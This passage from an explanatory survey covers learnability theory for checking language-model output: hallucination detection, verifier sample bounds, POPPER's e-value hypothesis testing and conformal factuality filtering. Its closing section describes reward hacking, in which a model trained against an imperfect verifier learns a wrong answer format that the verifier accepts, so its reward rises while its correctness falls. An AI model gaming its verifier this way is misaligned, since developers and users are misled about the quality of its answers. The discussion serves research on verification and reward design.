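In other words, once the learner has seen *T*, no smaller set in the collection still fits. For example, the set of multiples of *i* has the tell-tale {*i*}. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale in Gold's collection, because any finite *T* with largest member *m* is also contained in {1, …, *m*}.

Gold proved that every *countable* collection (one whose sets can be put in a numbered list) is identifiable if the adversary must also show non-members and label everything correctly. The learner guesses the first set in the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong set ahead of *K* disagrees with *K* about some number, and the learner rejects that set when the number appears. In the drug example, a single unsafe dose rules out "every dose is safe", which no number of safe doses could do.

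### Detecting hallucination from true statements

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adapts Gold's game to detecting hallucinations. Let *K* be the set of true statements and *G* the set of statements a model can produce. The model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*. At each step, a detector sees another true statement, asks whether particular statements belong to *G*, and says whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if, for any *K* and *G*, all its answers are correct after some step.

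They proved that such a detector exists for a countable collection exactly when the collection is identifiable. Suppose first that a learner can identify *K*. At step *t*, the detector checks the first *t* statements in a fixed list of all statements. If any of them is in *G* but not in the learner's current guess, it reports that the model hallucinates. Once the guess is right, the detector can't raise a false alarm, and it will eventually reach any falsehood in *G*.

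For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. The learner runs it on each candidate set *Lᵢ* as if the set were a model's output, then guesses the first candidate that contains every example so far and that the detector currently clears. A candidate that lacks some true statement fails the first test when that statement appears. A candidate that contains all of *K* and something more always passes the first test, but the detector eventually reports that it hallucinates, so only *K* survives both tests.

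Gold's collection therefore has no detector that works from true statements alone. The June 2025 version of the paper gives the multiples of *i* as another such case, which appears to be a mistake because the smallest number seen identifies the set. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

The impossibility result applies to auditing everything a model might ever say. Checking a single claim is easier, because a detector can label the claim false until it appears among the true statements, and true from then on. This satisfies the definition for any collection but is useless in practice, because the detector rejects every true claim until someone else has established it.

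Some collections that are not identifiable still allow a much better check of single claims. In the drug example, a verifier can accept a dose once its examples include an equal or higher safe dose. It never accepts an unsafe dose and eventually accepts every safe one. It still can't determine whether there is a limit, but a doctor can check a single prescription without knowing that.

### What labelled falsehoods add

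Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives false statements and every statement eventually appears with a correct label. In their proof, the detector reports that the model hallucinates once it sees a statement in *G* that is labelled false. Such a statement exists only if the model hallucinates, and if one exists, it must eventually appear in the list.

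This detector looks up the model's statements in a growing list of known falsehoods, and its only information about which statements are false comes from the labels. It follows a fixed procedure and never generalises from one statement to another, so it doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't use the collection of candidate sets, so the proof works for uncountable collections too, as long as the statements themselves can be put in a numbered list.

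The theorem also gives no bound on how long detection takes. A report of hallucination is final, but "no hallucination" may only mean that the relevant falsehood hasn't appeared yet, and the detector can't distinguish this from a model that doesn't hallucinate. Every statement must also be labeled correctly. If one true statement is labeled false and the model produces it, the detector will report hallucination permanently. Karbasi and colleagues leave open the questions of noisy labels, how many false examples are needed and how much computation is required.

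They also present the result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That goes too far, because the theorem needs labels that mark whether statements are true, while human raters indicate which responses they prefer. *Machine Bullshit* found that this training weakened the link between a model's claims and the facts.

Li and colleagues show that learning from examples labeled true can fail when even one of them is false. Suppose that exactly one claim in an infinite database is false, and that a list of supposedly true claims may contain one error. The list may then include every claim in the database. Such a list is the same whichever claim is false, so no learner can identify the false claim from it.

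They also study a weaker kind of feedback, in which each observation is a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true. Two sources that contradict each other on a yes-or-no question provide such a pair. In the database example, these pairs work better than the list, because every correct pair includes the false claim. A learner can find the false claim by counting how many pairs leave out each claim, even if finitely many pairs are wrong.

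However, a learner given only pairs cannot tell a set from its complement if the collection contains both, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every pair valid. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a similar objection to contrast-consistent search, whose training requires only that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts.

### How many examples are enough

A practical guarantee must hold after a finite number of examples. In the standard theory, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a learner must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to verifiers that check whether each step of a step-by-step solution, or *reasoning trace*, follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

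Let *H* be a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The training data are random traces, each labelled with the position of its first faulty step, if it has one. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate with an error above ε agrees with *m* random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, so the chance that any such candidate survives is at most |*H*|(1 − ε)^*m*. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

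*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 369 traces. For an infinite *H*, the *VC dimension* plays the role of ln |*H*|, with an added factor that grows with the logarithm of trace length. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of verdicts.

This guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the training data. A model told that its solution was rejected will change it and try again, so feedback from the verifier leads to traces unlike the verifier's training data. Even without that change, repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong solution is accepted. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions and a model submits 20 independent wrong ones, the chance that at least one is accepted is 64%.

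Balcan and colleagues therefore define stricter goals, under which a verifier must reject every faulty trace for a problem, however the trace was produced. The table uses the same values of ε and δ. In the last row, the verifier may also fail to accept a fraction η = 0.05 of the correct solutions to a problem.

| Goal | Training data | Sufficient number | With a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
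| Rarely wrong on traces like those in training | Traces labelled with the first faulty step | (1/ε)(ln \|*H*\| + ln(1/δ)) | 369 traces |
| On most problems, accepts all reference solutions and no other trace | Every reference solution to each problem | (1/ε)(ln \|*H*\| + ln(1/δ)) | 369 problems |
| Never accepts a faulty trace, and on most problems accepts most correct ones | One random correct solution to each problem | (1/(ηε))(\|*H*\| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) | About 277 million problems |

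The goal in the middle row takes little effort to reach because a program can make the false examples. Suppose a problem has one reference solution of ten steps, each chosen from 100 possible steps. Following the solution up to each step and then making one of the 99 wrong choices gives 990 faulty beginnings, alongside the ten correct ones. This method requires a finite set of possible steps and a complete list of the few correct solutions. A valid proof that isn't on the list counts as faulty, so the verifier is sound and complete only relative to the list.

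A program could also use such a strict verifier to write the solution, by trying all 100 possibilities at each step and keeping the one that the verifier accepts. This would take at most 1,000 checks. In general, checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, if a logic puzzle has a single solution, a program can check a completed answer quickly, but under a standard conjecture, no fast program can solve every such puzzle.

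The verifier in the last row learns from correct solutions alone. It accepts a trace only if every candidate that fits the training data accepts it. The perfect verifier is always one of these candidates, so the learned verifier never accepts a faulty trace on any problem. However, the number of training examples it needs grows with |*H*| instead of its logarithm, and for some classes no method avoids this.

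Other classes are much easier. Suppose that for any two candidates in *H*, the rule that accepts only what both accept is also in *H*. Then the VC dimension again determines the number of examples needed. The drug example has this property, because accepting only the doses that two limits both allow is the same as using the lower limit.

All three results assume that *H* contains a perfect verifier. Nobody can confirm this for a neural network checking ordinary prose, so the numbers describe what is possible under good conditions but don't predict a real system's error rate.

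### Learning from mistakes during use

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose every trace, perhaps in response to earlier verdicts, instead of assuming that traces come from a fixed source. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step. The measure of performance is the total number of mistakes the verifier makes.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the verifier can use a majority vote, rejecting a trace at the first step that at least half of the remaining candidates reject. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so the verifier makes at most log₂ |*H*| mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step can make up to |*H*| − 1 mistakes, all of them wrong rejections.

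There are useful options in between. If a verifier may make at most *k* false positives, its total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest *m* for which

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ |*H*|,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *m*. For a million candidates, the formula gives these limits:

| False positives allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
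|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

For some classes, the difference is even greater. Suppose exactly one of a million traces is faulty and each candidate rejects a different one. A verifier that must never accept a faulty trace has to reject each new trace it sees, and can be wrong 999,999 times. Allowing it to accept one faulty trace reduces this to a single mistake, because it can accept everything until the expert points out the faulty trace. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm that one acceptance would do.

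A learned verifier can also make a weak model much more reliable. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step when all previous steps are correct. Its chance of writing a correct 20-step solution is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model gets up to 20 attempts per step, the chance of failing at one or more steps is at most 20 × 0.5²⁰, or about 0.002%. With an imperfect verifier, the chance of a wrong solution depends on how often the verifier accepts incorrect steps, while rejecting correct steps mainly leads the system to answer "I don't know". The expert's standard must also require progress, or the model could write valid steps that don't bring it closer to a solution.

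*Verify to Amplify* also compares two ways of training the verifier. In *behaviour cloning*, the verifier learns by imitation from records of a model working with an expert. In interactive training, the verifier makes its own decisions during the work and the expert corrects them. For a specially built class with VC dimension *d*, a verifier that imitates *m* records must either reject correct steps at a rate that doesn't shrink as *m* grows, or accept faulty steps at a rate of at least about *d*/*m*. Interactive training lowers the rate of accepting faulty steps to about 1/*m*. If *d* is 100 and *m* is 10,000, these two acceptance rates are about 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

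The proof uses a model that, after a verifier rejects one of its correct steps, often proposes a particular faulty step that it otherwise almost never writes. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the records don't contain this behaviour. A verifier trained to imitate the expert sometimes does reject a correct step, and must then judge a faulty step for which it has no labelled examples. Interactive training exposes the verifier to the steps that follow its own mistakes.

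This doesn't show that interaction always helps. *Verify to Amplify* cites earlier work in which imitation matched interactive methods on total error, and even in the constructed class the interactive verifier still wrongly rejects at a rate of about *d*/*m*. Interaction reduces wrong acceptances, which are the more dangerous kind of error. The results for He and colleagues' fact-checking agent are loosely consistent with a benefit from interaction. The agent did much better after practising its own searches than after imitating GPT-4o, but the two versions also differed in their training signal.

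### From generating text to classifying it

A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will probably write false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for *base models*, which have only been pretrained.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The training text follows a distribution *p* and contains no errors, and the model produces statements with distribution *q*. To turn the model into a classifier, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and let *A* be the set of these statements. The *Is-It-Valid* test draws half its statements from *p* and half at random from *E*. If err_IIV is the classifier's error on this test and err is the share of errors in what the model writes, then

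err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ, where δ = |*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|.

(This δ has nothing to do with the one in PAC learning.) To see why the inequality holds, write the classifier's mistakes as valid statements outside *A* and errors inside it:

2 · err_IIV = *p*(*V* ∖ *A*) + |*E* ∩ *A*|/|*E*|.

1. Each error in *A* has a model probability above 1/|*E*|, so the last term is at most *q*(*E* ∩ *A*).
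2. The text contains no errors, so *p*(*V* ∖ *A*) = 1 − *p*(*A*). This is at most 1 − *q*(*A*) + δ, which equals *q*(*E* ∖ *A*) + *q*(*V* ∖ *A*) + δ.
3. Each valid statement outside *A* has a model probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so *q*(*V* ∖ *A*) ≤ |*V*|/|*E*|.

Adding these up gives 2 · err_IIV ≤ *q*(*E*) + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ, and *q*(*E*) is err.

Suppose the statements give the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally common in the text. The model knows 800 of the birthdays and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates for the other 200 people. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The classifier recognises the 800 known birthdays and calls everything else an error, so it is wrong about 20% of the valid statements, or 10% of the whole test. In this example δ is 0, and the bound is

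err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 ≈ 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

The δ term measures a simple form of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training doesn't necessarily keep δ small.

A related bound uses only the training data. If facts follow no pattern, a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the total probability of unseen facts. Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends their result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". If 20% of birthday examples concern a person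 who appears only once, a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem's correction terms lower the bound, especially for small data sets. With δ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0% for 100 million examples, but only 7.7% for one million.

These bounds use the model's own probabilities as the classifier, so they don't limit an outside verifier. A registry of births could classify every birthday correctly even while the model was still guessing. The bounds do show that a model can't fill such gaps on its own, because reasoning can't produce an arbitrary date that was missing from the data.

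Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

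The usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − 9(1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only if *c* is above 0.9. In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again argue that both next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

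### Errors at a limited rate

A 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan seems to contradict this pessimism about generation. In their version of Gold's game, the learner has to produce unseen members of *K* instead of naming *K*, and it may make any finite number of errors first. They proved that this is possible from true examples alone for every countable collection of infinite sets, including many that are not identifiable. Together with Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, this means that an algorithm can learn to write only true statements in cases where no detector could learn to audit every possible model.

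The results differ because they make different assumptions. Kalai and colleagues study a model that has seen a finite sample and must match the training text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can take as long as it needs and may stick to statements that the examples make safe. Their 2024 theorem also doesn't cover birthdays without a pattern. If there are infinitely many people and any assignment of dates is possible, the collection of possible assignments is uncountable, and the adversary can wait for the learner to guess each date and then choose a different one.

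Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relax the goal by allowing errors to continue forever at a limited rate. If *W*(*t*) is the number of errors in the first *t* outputs, the long-run rate is at most β when

lim sup *W*(*t*)/*t* ≤ β as *t* → ∞.

An algorithm with an error rate of 0 can still make infinitely many errors. If it errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 outputs and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and keeps falling toward 0.

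Some collections are learnable at rate 0 but not with a finite number of errors. For every β above 0, another collection is learnable at rate β but at no lower rate, and for some collections an adversary can prevent any algorithm from producing even one correct new statement. All of these collections are uncountable, since the 2024 theorem already covers the countable ones. The results therefore don't change the detection theorems, but they show that it is sometimes impossible to stop making errors eventually, even when a low error rate is achievable. They don't give a value of β for any real subject or model.

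A low error rate can also be misleading because, as Panigrahi and colleagues point out, an algorithm can lower its rate by repeating correct statements. A model that wrote 99 copies of one true sentence for each new falsehood would have an error rate of 1%, although nearly all its distinct statements would be false. They therefore also study algorithms that aren't allowed to repeat themselves, and find the same kind of hierarchy. Their paper concerns generation, so it doesn't settle whether a detector could learn to tell when the density of a model's hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold, a question Karbasi and colleagues left open.

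## Free exploration under a fixed error limit

Anyone who keeps testing a false hypothesis will probably find a test that supports it eventually, just as an imperfect verifier will probably accept a wrong solution if a model keeps submitting them. A language model that designs its own tests and decides when to stop can easily run into this problem. Some systems therefore let the model choose the tests but use a fixed statistical rule to decide what the results show.

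*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. One example hypothesis in the paper is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), an immune protein. The *null hypothesis* is that it does not. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so a small p-value is evidence against the null.

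1. A design agent reads the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests and a description of the available data tables. It proposes a test of something that should hold if the null is true, such as "ZAP70 activity is not correlated with the activity of IL-2 genes".
2. Another language model rates the test's relevance to the hypothesis, and the system discards tests with low ratings.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the test and returns a p-value.
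4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen error limit, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a maximum number.

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the one the user wants to check. If it fails to refute the null, the user's hypothesis is unproven, but the prompt for the final summary tells the model to report that hypothesis as false. This is the same mistake as treating a missing database record as a refutation.

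### Why the agent can decide when to stop

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER uses the formula

*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

Under the null, a valid p-value falls below any level *t* with probability at most *t*. In the borderline case, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the average of *e* is

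∫₀¹ κ*p*^(κ−1) d*p* = 1.

With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes *e* = 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1 and leaves the product unchanged. Smaller p-values raise the product and larger ones lower it.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all of it in every round of a game that is fair at best. If *W*ᵢ is the product after round *i* and the null is true, then

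E[*W*ᵢ | earlier data] = *W*ᵢ₋₁ · E[*e*ᵢ | earlier data] ≤ *W*ᵢ₋₁.

A gambler who can't see the future can't make such a game profitable by choosing when to leave. So the final product also averages at most 1, no matter when the agent stops. Because the product is never negative, if it reached 1/α with probability above α, those cases alone would push the average above 1. The probability of accepting a false hypothesis is therefore at most α.

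This freedom means the system requires stronger evidence. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10, so a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less instead of the usual 0.1. Two equally strong tests each need a p-value of 0.025 or less.

### The ZAP70 example

Huang and colleagues report four rounds of tests for ZAP70. The first result implies κ = 0.5, because a p-value of 1 always gives an e-value of κ.

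| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product if the failed round is skipped | Product if the failed round counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interaction between ZAP70 and proteins of the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway genes | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effects of genetic variants that change ZAP70 activity | Test failed | – | 2.67 | 1.33 |
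| 4 | Link between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 61.5 | 30.7 |

The published total is 30.78, which matches the last column apart from rounding. However, the paper's pseudocode leaves failed tests out of the product, which would give about 61.5. Both totals are above 10, so the system accepts the hypothesis either way.

The difference could matter in other cases. Huang and colleagues warn in a footnote to their conference version that ignoring failures can make the result invalid if failure is related to the e-value the test would have produced. For example, code might crash more often on data that would have given weak evidence. The calculation in the example is safer than the published algorithm because it counts a failure as 0.5, and no completed test can give an e-value below that.

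### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three benchmarks, using α = 0.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. DiscoveryBench contains 86 published findings from six fields, including sociology and economics. The other two concern genes that may regulate the immune proteins IL-2 or interferon-gamma. The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data to remove any real relationship. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that a system accepts.

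| Method | DiscoveryBench: false positives / power | IL-2: false positives / power | Interferon-gamma: false positives / power |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| Self-Refine (a model that revises its own code) | 11.7% / 47.6% | 10.0% / 18.3% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
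| ReAct (a model that alternates reasoning and code) | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

Fisher's method is an older way of combining p-values that requires independent tests and doesn't allow for optional stopping. As expected, it exceeded the error limit on every benchmark.

The paper reports that POPPER's error rate stayed below the 10% limit everywhere, but on DiscoveryBench it was 10.3%. The excess could easily be chance, since the standard deviation over five runs was 2.0 points. The paper counts a method as controlling its errors if 10% lies within one standard deviation of its result. By that rule, Self-Refine should also pass on DiscoveryBench, where its standard deviation was 2.8 points, but the paper marks it as failing. POPPER's power on DiscoveryBench was 67% higher than ReAct's but only 34% higher than Self-Refine's.

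The choice of language model made a much larger difference. On the IL-2 benchmark, POPPER accepted 3.1% of false hypotheses with OpenAI's o1 and 78.0% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The theorem applies to any model that meets its assumptions, so the weaker model must have violated them.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tested two IL-2 hypotheses each, using the same data. *POPPER* (Jin, 2025), the slides for a talk on the system, gives power of 66.7% for both the experts and POPPER, and error rates of 11.1% for the experts and 22.2% for POPPER. With only nine false hypotheses, the two error rates differ by a single case. This is weak evidence that POPPER is as accurate as experts, but it finished in about a tenth of the time and ran 2.5 times as many tests.

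If most of the hypotheses tested are false, many of the accepted ones can be false too, as with any verifier. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest stricter limits for large batches. For 100 hypotheses, requiring a product of 1,000 for each keeps the chance of any false acceptance to at most 10%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- *Implication*: if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true too.
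- *Valid evidence*: given the data used so far, each new e-value averages at most 1 under its own null. The model's training must also be independent of the data.
- *Stopping*: the decision to stop depends only on data already used.

A program can enforce the stopping condition exactly, but the implication condition is much harder to enforce. It connects a statistical test to a sentence in ordinary language, as a translation connects a formal statement to its source.

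In one published run, the agent tests the hypothesis that the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2. It checks whether the activity of the two genes is correlated across tissues and gets a p-value of 0.031. But two genes can both be active in immune tissue without one regulating the other, so the null of "no correlation" can be false even when GRAP2 doesn't regulate IL-2. The p-value would then be valid evidence of a correlation, but the theorem would not limit the chance of wrongly concluding that GRAP2 regulates IL-2. The relevance checker scored this test 0.8 out of 1 and let it through, though its output included the caveat that correlation is not definitive proof of causation.

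The checker's instructions partly explain this. It is told to rate the strength of the evidence, the mechanistic connection and the predictive value of the test, but not to check whether the test's null follows from the main null. The design agent's prompt does include this question, so the system relies on the agent to criticise its own proposal. Three of the researchers rated a sample of 90 proposals using the checker's scale. They rated 77% as strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker, and the two sets of ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.55.

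The measured error rates do little to show how often correlations with a common cause mislead the tests. Shuffling the data should destroy those correlations along with the ones due to regulation, so a test that would mislead on real data can still give correct results on shuffled data. The experiment is better at exposing tests that measure the wrong thing. In one false positive, the agent planned to look for variants near the gene RAB39A that affect immune traits related to IL-2, but tested only whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A. The relevance check evidently prevents many errors, since removing it raised the IL-2 error rate from 8.2% to 34.0%.

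*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) separates how to collect data efficiently from what the data are used to test, two questions that are often mixed up in automated discovery. A test can have high expected information gain and still address the wrong question.

The evidence must also be new. Suppose an agent gets a p-value of 0.05 and runs the same test twice more on the same data. Each e-value is 0.5/√0.05, or about 2.24, so the product is 11.2 and the system accepts the hypothesis, although the repeats added no information. Jin lists unused data among the conditions for a valid e-value. But in the GRAP2 run, the first two completed tests used the same table of gene activity. This is less severe than repeating a test exactly, because the two tests were different, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies. A model may also have learned during training which tests succeed on a public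 data set. Huang and colleagues recommend data that are unlikely to have been in the training text.

Code can run without errors and still produce an invalid p-value. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 identified outliers but still used linear regression, leading to a false discovery. The paper introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on artificial tasks with known answers. Jin's slides, by contrast, describe language models as good at getting valid p-values. But misinterpreted p-values were the most common problem in POPPER's 128 failed runs, affecting 35.9% of them.

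### Removing doubtful claims

Most claims in a model's answer don't come with a data set for computing p-values. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gets an error limit from labelled examples instead. Its method, *conformal factuality*, splits an answer into separate claims and removes the doubtful ones.

1. The model answers *n* calibration questions, and people label each claim in the answers as true or false.
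2. A scorer, which can be a language model, gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each question, a program records *r*, the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. Removing every claim with a score of *r* or less would leave only true claims.
4. The program sorts the *n* values of *r* and takes the *k*th smallest as its threshold, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
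5. For a new question, it removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

The guarantee is that

P(all remaining claims are true) ≥ 1 − α.

The new question has its own value of *r*, which isn't available to the program. If the question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, this value is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The formal requirement is *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration and new questions would not change any probabilities.

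Suppose there are nine calibration questions, with values of *r* of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.90. For an 80% guarantee, *k* is 8 and the threshold is 0.62. For 90%, *k* is 9 and the threshold is 0.90. An answer about Nozick might then lose these claims:

| Claim | Score | 80% guarantee | 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick taught at Harvard | 0.95 | Kept | Kept |
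| He wrote *Philosophical Explanations* | 0.88 | Kept | Removed |
| The book appeared in 1981 | 0.70 | Kept | Removed |
| His account of knowledge first appeared in 1988 | 0.55 | Removed | Removed |

To meet the 90% guarantee, the program removes two true claims along with the false one. For a 95% guarantee, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the program would have to remove every claim. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration questions.

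The guarantee holds no matter how bad the scorer is. A poor scorer gives some false claims high scores, which raises the threshold and removes more true claims. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers from about 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The answers kept most of their claims.

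A 90% guarantee is an average over questions. If four in five questions are common, a system that is right on 99% of the common ones and 54% of the rare ones still reaches 90% overall. A claim counts as "true" if a chosen reference, such as a set of Wikipedia pages, supports it.

The method scores each claim separately, so in a chain of reasoning it may remove a step and keep a conclusion that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to such cases.

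### When too little text remains

The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct, much as *TruthfulQA* counts "No comment" as truthful. If a system returns an empty answer for 60% of questions and is fully correct on 75% of the others, its score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90%, although a quarter of its non-empty answers contain an error.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often any text remained after filtering and how often it was still enough to answer the question. They used biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and gave the models a relevant reference text each time, so poor search results can't explain the failures. At high factuality targets, the filter often left little or nothing useful.

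Larger scorers didn't reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as one with 32 billion. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the general language models on the biographies. Chen and colleagues say it needed over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, one of those language models, but their own estimates for texts of equal length give a factor of about 29. That is still a large reduction for a system that has to score every claim.

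Filtering can't add missing facts, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that it often makes responses incomplete or unhelpful. The paper instead proposes calibrating how the model generates its answer, to sample whole responses from a region of high confidence so that nothing has to be cut afterwards.

### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter without exchangeability. In one experiment, they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by smaller models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scorers still met the target with one model, but they removed many more true claims and didn't consistently meet the target with other models.

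In another experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. The share of correct answers fell sharply below the target. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but it made the threshold so strict that far more answers were empty. Developers would also have to know roughly how many such falsehoods to expect.

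A model may need recalibration when its settings change, even if it answers the same kind of question. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (October 2026) studied conformal methods with eight small language models and four data sets. It varied *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Changing these settings after calibration altered the scores enough to break the guarantee. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use.

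A verifier that keeps learning makes this problem worse, because each update can change its scores. Its developers would need to recalibrate it with labelled answers from the updated system, or show that the old threshold still works. POPPER uses the same threshold, 1/α, for every agent, so it doesn't need a new one when its agent changes. However, the results with Claude 3.5 Haiku show that this threshold provides little protection against invalid tests.

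## What happens when a model is trained against its verifier

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts steadily reinforces errors the verifier misses, because every update makes accepted answers more likely, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 answers from an untrained model. It accepts all 400 correct answers and 10 of the 600 wrong ones, so 99% of its verdicts are right. The 10 wrong answers it accepts share an odd format. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of all 410 accepted answers. If the odd format is easier to produce than a correct solution, the model may end up using it for every problem. The same verifier would then be wrong every time.

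Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process with two quantities. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is

*p*(1 − *q*).

The average reward is *p*. In the example, *p* starts at 0.41 and *q* at about 0.024. If training raises *p* to 0.95 and *q* to 0.70, the reward more than doubles while the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 28.5%. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but the result the designer wanted stays the same or gets worse.

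### The signal factor J

Let ρ⁺ be a verifier's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ its false-negative rate. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

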